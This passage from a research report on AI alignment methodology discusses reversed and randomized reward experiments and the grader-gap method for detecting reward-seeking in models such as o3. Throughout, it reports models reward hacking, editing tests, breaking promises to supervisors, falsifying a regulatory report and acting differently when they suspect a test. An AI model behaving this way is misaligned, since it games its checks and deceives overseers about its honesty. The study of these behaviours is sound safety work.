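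These experiments support the claim that rewarded cheating can cause broad misalignment in some models, and that calling the cheating acceptable can prevent it. They don't support the claim that rewarded cheating generally causes broad misalignment, and nobody has yet shown which difference between the setups explains the mixed results.

### Reversed and random arms are rare

Very little work from 2026 reverses the reward for an undesired behavior, and none of the experiments above randomizes it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) comes nearest, reversing a reward within a single training run. Each harmful request appeared twice, once in plain words and once rewritten as a mathematics problem. Training rewarded answering the rewritten version and penalized answering the plain one. Over 60 updates, the share of rewritten requests that gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully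 rose from 8% to 82%, while its behavior on plain requests barely changed.

Both versions went through the same updates to the same weights, so training in general can't explain the difference. The design has two gaps. The model gave no harmful answers to plain requests at the start, so the penalty had nothing to reduce. The mathematical style was also rewarded in every run, and it may be an easier disguise to learn. Researchers usually solve this second problem by *counterbalancing*, which here means choosing two equally unusual styles and rewarding each in half of the runs.

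Khursheed and colleagues also report two controls that each changed how a result should be interpreted. Models first trained on a list of rules, including one against causing harm, were slower to learn to answer harmful requests. The rule against harm does not seem to explain this, because a model trained without that rule was slowed about as much. In a separate experiment, training on exploitable coding tasks made one model lie more on an honesty test, but so did training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable.

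The second result, like the drifting Olmo control, suggests that reinforcement learning can weaken good behavior even if the reward doesn't favor bad behavior. A random arm is the natural way to measure this non-directional effect. For example, researchers could leave a loophole open in a coding environment but shuffle the test results among the answers to each problem. If the model still became more deceptive, the incentive to cheat would not be the reason.

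### When the control itself is dangerous

If the original reward favors cheating, the reversed arm is the safe one, because it trains a model not to cheat. But reversing a reward for good conduct trains a model to behave badly. For example, to use reversal to test whether a reward for refusing dangerous requests causes refusals, researchers have to train a model to comply with those requests. The harm may also spread beyond the behavior they meant to reverse, as it did in the arms that rewarded inaccurate advice.

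Publishing such an experiment can help people who want to build harmful models. Khursheed and colleagues argue that their recipe adds little risk, because earlier work had already described the danger and because it requires control over the training reward. They print harmful answers only as short excerpts.

A company that rents out training may also interfere with a reversed reward to defend against harmful training. *Bait* (2026) proposes a defense that places openly harmful answers among the model's own and compares the average rewards of the two sets. If the harmful answers score higher, the service replaces the rewards with ones that penalize learning from that group. A reversed safety reward would trigger this defense. Researchers who didn't know about it might conclude that the reversed reward had no effect, even though the model was never trained on it. They should ask the provider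 about such defenses first and check the advantages if they can.

Several substitutes keep much of the evidence:

| Substitute | What it can still show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the loophole or removing the component | Whether the behavior would have appeared anyway | Whether its direction depends on the reward's |
| Shuffling the component within each group | Whether updates and variation in reward are enough | The same |
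| Reversing the reward in a small, isolated model | Whether the direction matters in that model | Whether larger models respond alike |
| Reversing a harmless stand-in | Whether this kind of training can steer a preference | Whether safety training would resist |

Removing or shuffling a reward is enough to test most claims that it caused bad behavior, because the main question is usually whether the behavior would have occurred without the reward. These controls don't show whether reversing the reward would reverse the behavior, but that matters little for a loophole that rewards only cheating. Shuffling can still cause harm, because replacing a safety reward with noise removes a protection and, as the Qwen experiments showed, random rewards can strengthen a habit the model already has.

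Small models make full reversals practical. One run of the Qwen3-4B benchmark took about three hours on four GPUs, so six seeds in each of three arms would take about 216 GPU-hours. A clear effect in such a model is informative, but finding no effect is weaker evidence because misalignment has been so inconsistent in open models.

Harmless behaviors that a model doesn't show at first make good stand-ins for cheating and misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues taught their models to prefer certain cheeses, which made it easy to measure how well later training preserved what the models had learned. In one test of cheating, they asked for a thank-you note and said the score would depend on the number of words like "grateful". Researchers could reverse either reward without creating a dangerous model.

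If researchers need to run an actual reversal, they can keep it short. The harmful answers in the mathematical style had reached 82% after 60 updates, so the direction of the effect must have been visible well before that. Researchers can choose in advance a rate of harmful answers at which to stop the reversed run, then compare all arms at the update where it stopped. Afterwards they should delete the weights instead of relying on more training to repair the model. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with 200 harmless examples, but tampering in Anthropic's model persisted after training meant to remove its cause.

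## Reversing what a model is told or believes is rewarded

The experiments so far test how changing a reward affects what training produces. Another kind of experiment starts with a trained model and reverses only what the model believes is rewarded. If the model's behavior follows the new belief, the model is reward-seeking in the sense introduced at the start of this report.

Reversing the reward during training and reversing what a model is told about the reward can give different results. Suppose training with a brevity bonus has given a model a fixed habit of writing short answers. Telling it that graders now prefer long answers may change nothing, even though the bonus caused the habit. A model that never received such a bonus might still shorten its answers when told that graders prefer short ones.

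### Stating an incentive in the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's belief about what is rewarded is through the prompt. This corresponds to the half of the balanced placebo design that varies what people are told. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and calendar problems under two prompts. One praised caution and rewarded hedging when the model was unsure, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. They ran each combination of prompt and reasoning effort 24 times.

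At high reasoning effort, the model answered 19 problems correctly (79.2%) when the prompt praised caution and 16 (66.7%) when it praised competence. This difference could easily be due to chance, and at medium effort accuracy was 62.5% with both prompts. The model hedged more when the prompt praised caution (12.5% to 16.7% of answers, against 4.2%) and gave four confident wrong answers instead of eight. There was no neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether praising caution reduced the confident errors or praising competence added to them. Both prompts also described the desired style, so a model that only followed instructions would have changed its style in the same way, even if it didn't care about the reward.

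*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested stated incentives on a much larger scale, with six leading models and 13,590 scenarios. In two of the six tasks, the incentive changed what the model stood to gain. In a bargaining game, for example, a penalty for lying reduced the model's payoff. In the other four, the prompt only put more emphasis on a goal the model already had, such as selling a product or winning a debate. The incentive's average effect on manipulation (a standardized slope) was 0.250 and 0.181 in the first two tasks and between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four. Zaman and colleagues concluded that merely stated incentives are inert.

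That holds for the averages but not for every model. In one of the four tasks, models sorted a user's email under a system prompt that discouraged passing on messages about a certain topic. The average slope there was 0.079, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.203 and Grok 4's was 0.187, while the other four models' slopes were between 0 and 0.042. For Grok, the stated incentive had a larger effect than varying the instructions from forbidding manipulation to permitting it (0.166). The four incentives also gave the models little new information, so the small averages don't show how models would respond to learning that a grader wants the opposite of what they had assumed.

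Some models respond to what a prompt says is rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

But prompts are an unreliable way to measure this, because a model may doubt what it reads or recognize that it is being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' hand-picked examples, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between a user's and a grader's preferences was a test, and wrote its code the user's way. Another model sided with the user explicitly because it thought graders would reward that choice. Counting both answers as loyalty to the user would misclassify the second, which was an attempt to satisfy the graders.

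### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the belief through training. Their method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, trains a model further on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as established fact, so the model learns the claim in training instead of reading it in its prompt.

Most of the claims were about trivial Python style choices, such as whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop. One claim, from an invented screencast script, was that graders treat comprehensions as a strong sign of expertise. The documents described only what someone preferred, never how AI models behaved, so that the model couldn't change its style just by imitating models in the documents.

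Instilling one belief at a time did not show whom a model was trying to please, because the model could infer that others shared the same preference. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility *belief transfer* and found it in their early experiments. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. The shift was about the same size whichever authority the documents described.

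Their solution was to give the grader a rival with the opposite preference. They train two copies of the same model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature *f*, here comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

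*G* is the grader, *D* is the rival, and the subscripts show which style each prefers (¬*f* is the opposite of *f*).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 points toward the grader's preference. If the figures were swapped, the gap would be −30, and the model would be following users' preferences instead. Belief transfer can no longer explain a positive gap, because in the documents users explicitly want the opposite of what the grader wants. The gap is also twice the directional effect *D* defined earlier, calculated for a reversed belief instead of a reversed reward.

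A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because the gap measures only the relative influence of the grader and the users. Both copies would use comprehensions 55% of the time if the model ignored the documents or if it gave the grader and the users equal weight.

For their main comparisons, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. In the example, the odds of a comprehension are 70 to 30 in one copy and 40 to 60 in the other. The odds ratio is 3.5, and its natural logarithm is 1.25. A change from 1% to 5% gives 1.65, so a 4-point difference near 0% counts for more than a 30-point difference near 50%.

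The rival was users, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European regulation called the Digital Code Clarity Act. The regulation is a control. A coding model has no history of trying to satisfy it, so it provides a baseline for how much documents about an unfamiliar authority can influence the model. It also allows comparisons that leave out the grader, such as users versus the regulation. If training made models more obedient to all authorities, the gaps in those comparisons should grow too.

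### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task that involves breaking a promise. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on two other sets of tasks, one built around ethical dilemmas and one around programming exercises.

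The growth might occur because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The pairs without the grader only partly test this explanation, because better absorption would enlarge a preference the model already had but leave a gap near zero unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with others such as longer reasoning, and found that none explained the growth well.

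For every pair that included the grader, they estimated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew. That figure reflects the large number of programs they scored, but all four checkpoints come from one reinforcement-learning run, and each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged from 82% to 86%. The true variation is probably larger, because the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

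In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, but did not reproduce the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking, or the documents may not have given the model the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had warned about the second possibility after having to revise their documents and training settings extensively to get reliable results. Either way, the growth in o3 can't yet be considered a general consequence of reinforcement learning.

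### Honesty that depends on the grader

Preferences about quotation marks and loops are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain tool, which it needed to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

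| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A 78-point gap is far too large to come from variation between fine-tuned copies. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report.

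Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task didn't visibly make the late model less honest. It broke its promise 87% of the time with that belief, but it had done so about as often before the document training, so the rates don't quite support the conclusion that it lied because it expected lying to be rewarded. The opposite belief changed its behavior much more, making a model that usually broke its promise keep it 91% of the time, even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task finished.

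The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. In the late checkpoint, this non-directional effect may have hidden an increase in promise-breaking caused by the belief that finishing the task is rewarded. It doesn't affect the gap between the copies as long as both sets of documents produced it equally.

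The late model's honesty is the more worrying half of the result. A developer who tested only the second copy would see it keep its word nearly every time, and could not tell that its honesty depended on what it believed about its grader.

### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points between the grader and users on comprehensions.

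It did less well on the other three sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version having learned its intended preference least thoroughly, and they point out that gpt-oss-120b favored the grader even before this training. Compared with the original model, the version had still moved toward users, as intended. The change in the gap from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in any single version. Differences between the sets of documents, such as one authority being more believable, could shift a single gap but should mostly cancel when versions are compared.

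A second check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On comprehensions, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap from 33 points to 86, but Kimi's only from 2 to 15. This agrees with Redwood's independent report that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat faster and reasoned about reward more openly. None of the documents mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that specific behavior.

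### Documents about cheating

A model can also acquire beliefs about itself. At Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained pretrained models on one of two fictional worlds. In one, Anthropic's model Claude often cheats to maximize its reward. In the other, Claude never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. The table shows how often two of the models then cheated on new tasks:

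| Model | Before | Claude never cheats | Claude often cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The direction of the claim mattered in both. The effect was less consistent in two smaller models, where one didn't cheat more after the first kind of document and the other didn't cheat less after the second. The frequent-cheating corpus was also larger, at 150 million tokens versus 92 million for the no-cheating corpus, but most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens.

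Unlike cheating, reasoning about how to earn reward increased in the largest model whether the documents described a cheating Claude or an honest one. It rose from 0.5% of answers to 7.3% in the first case and to 2.2% in the second. Some of the documents about an honest Claude explained that serving the user is the best way to maximize reward, and these apparently taught the model to think about reward while making it cheat less.

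These documents described what Claude does, whereas Højmark and colleagues described only what others prefer. A model that cheats more after reading that Claude cheats may be acting out a description of itself, without believing that cheating is rewarded. Hu and colleagues also found that realistic further training removed most of the serious effects. For example, attempts to overwrite a Python program's tests fell to about zero. Smaller effects on milder cheating sometimes remained.

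Telling a model that a document is false may not reverse the document's effect. In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher added warnings to the beginning and end of documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, saying that the contents were false. Qwen3-30B-A3B learned about the exploits with or without the warnings. After reinforcement learning on problems with faulty tests, models trained on either version tended to cheat more than models trained on neither. The comparison is rough because each group had only two runs, and the runs without documents spent much of their training learning the answer format. The models that cheated also did so by writing the expected test results directly into their programs, rather than by using the exploits in the documents.

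The warnings were meant to instill the opposite belief, but the models mostly learned the same information anyway. Experiments that reverse a belief therefore also need a manipulation check. Højmark and colleagues asked each model directly what each authority preferred. Even models that answered correctly did not always recall the information during a complicated task.

### Demand characteristics

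Psychologists have long known that people in an experiment try to guess its purpose and often behave as they think the researcher wants. The cues they guess from are called *demand characteristics*. A volunteer who plays a guard in a study of prison life may act cruelly because the study seems to be about cruelty. The researcher then learns what the volunteer believes about the experiment, but very little about prisons.

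Language models may be especially prone to this because their pretraining data contains a lot about reward models, safety tests and the behavior developers hope to see. On this account, a model can recognize what looks like a test, work out its purpose and answer accordingly without wanting reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens this reasoning because good guesses about the grader tend to score well. Consistent with this account, an earlier study of the same o3 run found that the share of transcripts in which the model discussed being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one.

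This is a serious rival explanation when the incentive is in the prompt, because a model that hedges after reading praise for caution may have guessed that the experimenter wanted hedging. The contrastive documents avoid the most obvious cue by keeping the preference out of the test prompt. Højmark and colleagues also searched the answers for signs that the models doubted the implanted beliefs and found no clear cases. But a promise to a supervisor followed by a strong temptation still looks like a test, and the documents may have given the model its idea of what the test rewards.

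The grader gap can't separate these readings and wasn't designed to. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake, uses it to protect some other goal, or has merely learned to answer tests in the expected way. The difference affects what the model is likely to do when nobody is grading it. If the behavior is a response to test-like cues, it should fade in ordinary work without those cues. A model that uses approval to protect another goal might instead start pursuing that goal. Repeating the promise experiment with the same two sets of documents, in a setting the model believes is real use, would help distinguish these cases.

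### Where the disposition came from

Reversing a belief shows what a model responds to now, but not which reward, if any, made the model that way. Many tasks, graders and updates separate the early and late o3 checkpoints, and any of them could have widened the gap. The models that learned to cheat have the same problem, because Højmark and colleagues compared them with versions that had not had Redwood's training. The rise from 33 to 86 points could have come from the reward for cheating or from any reinforcement learning on programming tasks with automatic tests.

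The disposition also doesn't have to come from a reward. Hu and colleagues' largest model began to reason about reward after being trained on documents, before any reinforcement learning.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of reversal to find the source of a behavior. They would train one arm with editable tests, one with protected tests, and one with editable tests but shuffled results. They would then make two copies of each trained model, train the copies on opposite documents about the grader, and compare the gap between copies across the arms. With six seeds per arm, one style feature and one rival, this takes 18 training runs and 36 rounds of document training. If the gap widened only with editable tests and real results, that would suggest the reward for cheating was the cause. If it widened just as much with protected tests, ordinary rewards for passing would be enough to explain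 it.

Another approach is to measure the pressures during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applied to a run like o3's, it might show when, and on which tasks, reward-seeking began to increase reward, and therefore which reward to reverse first.
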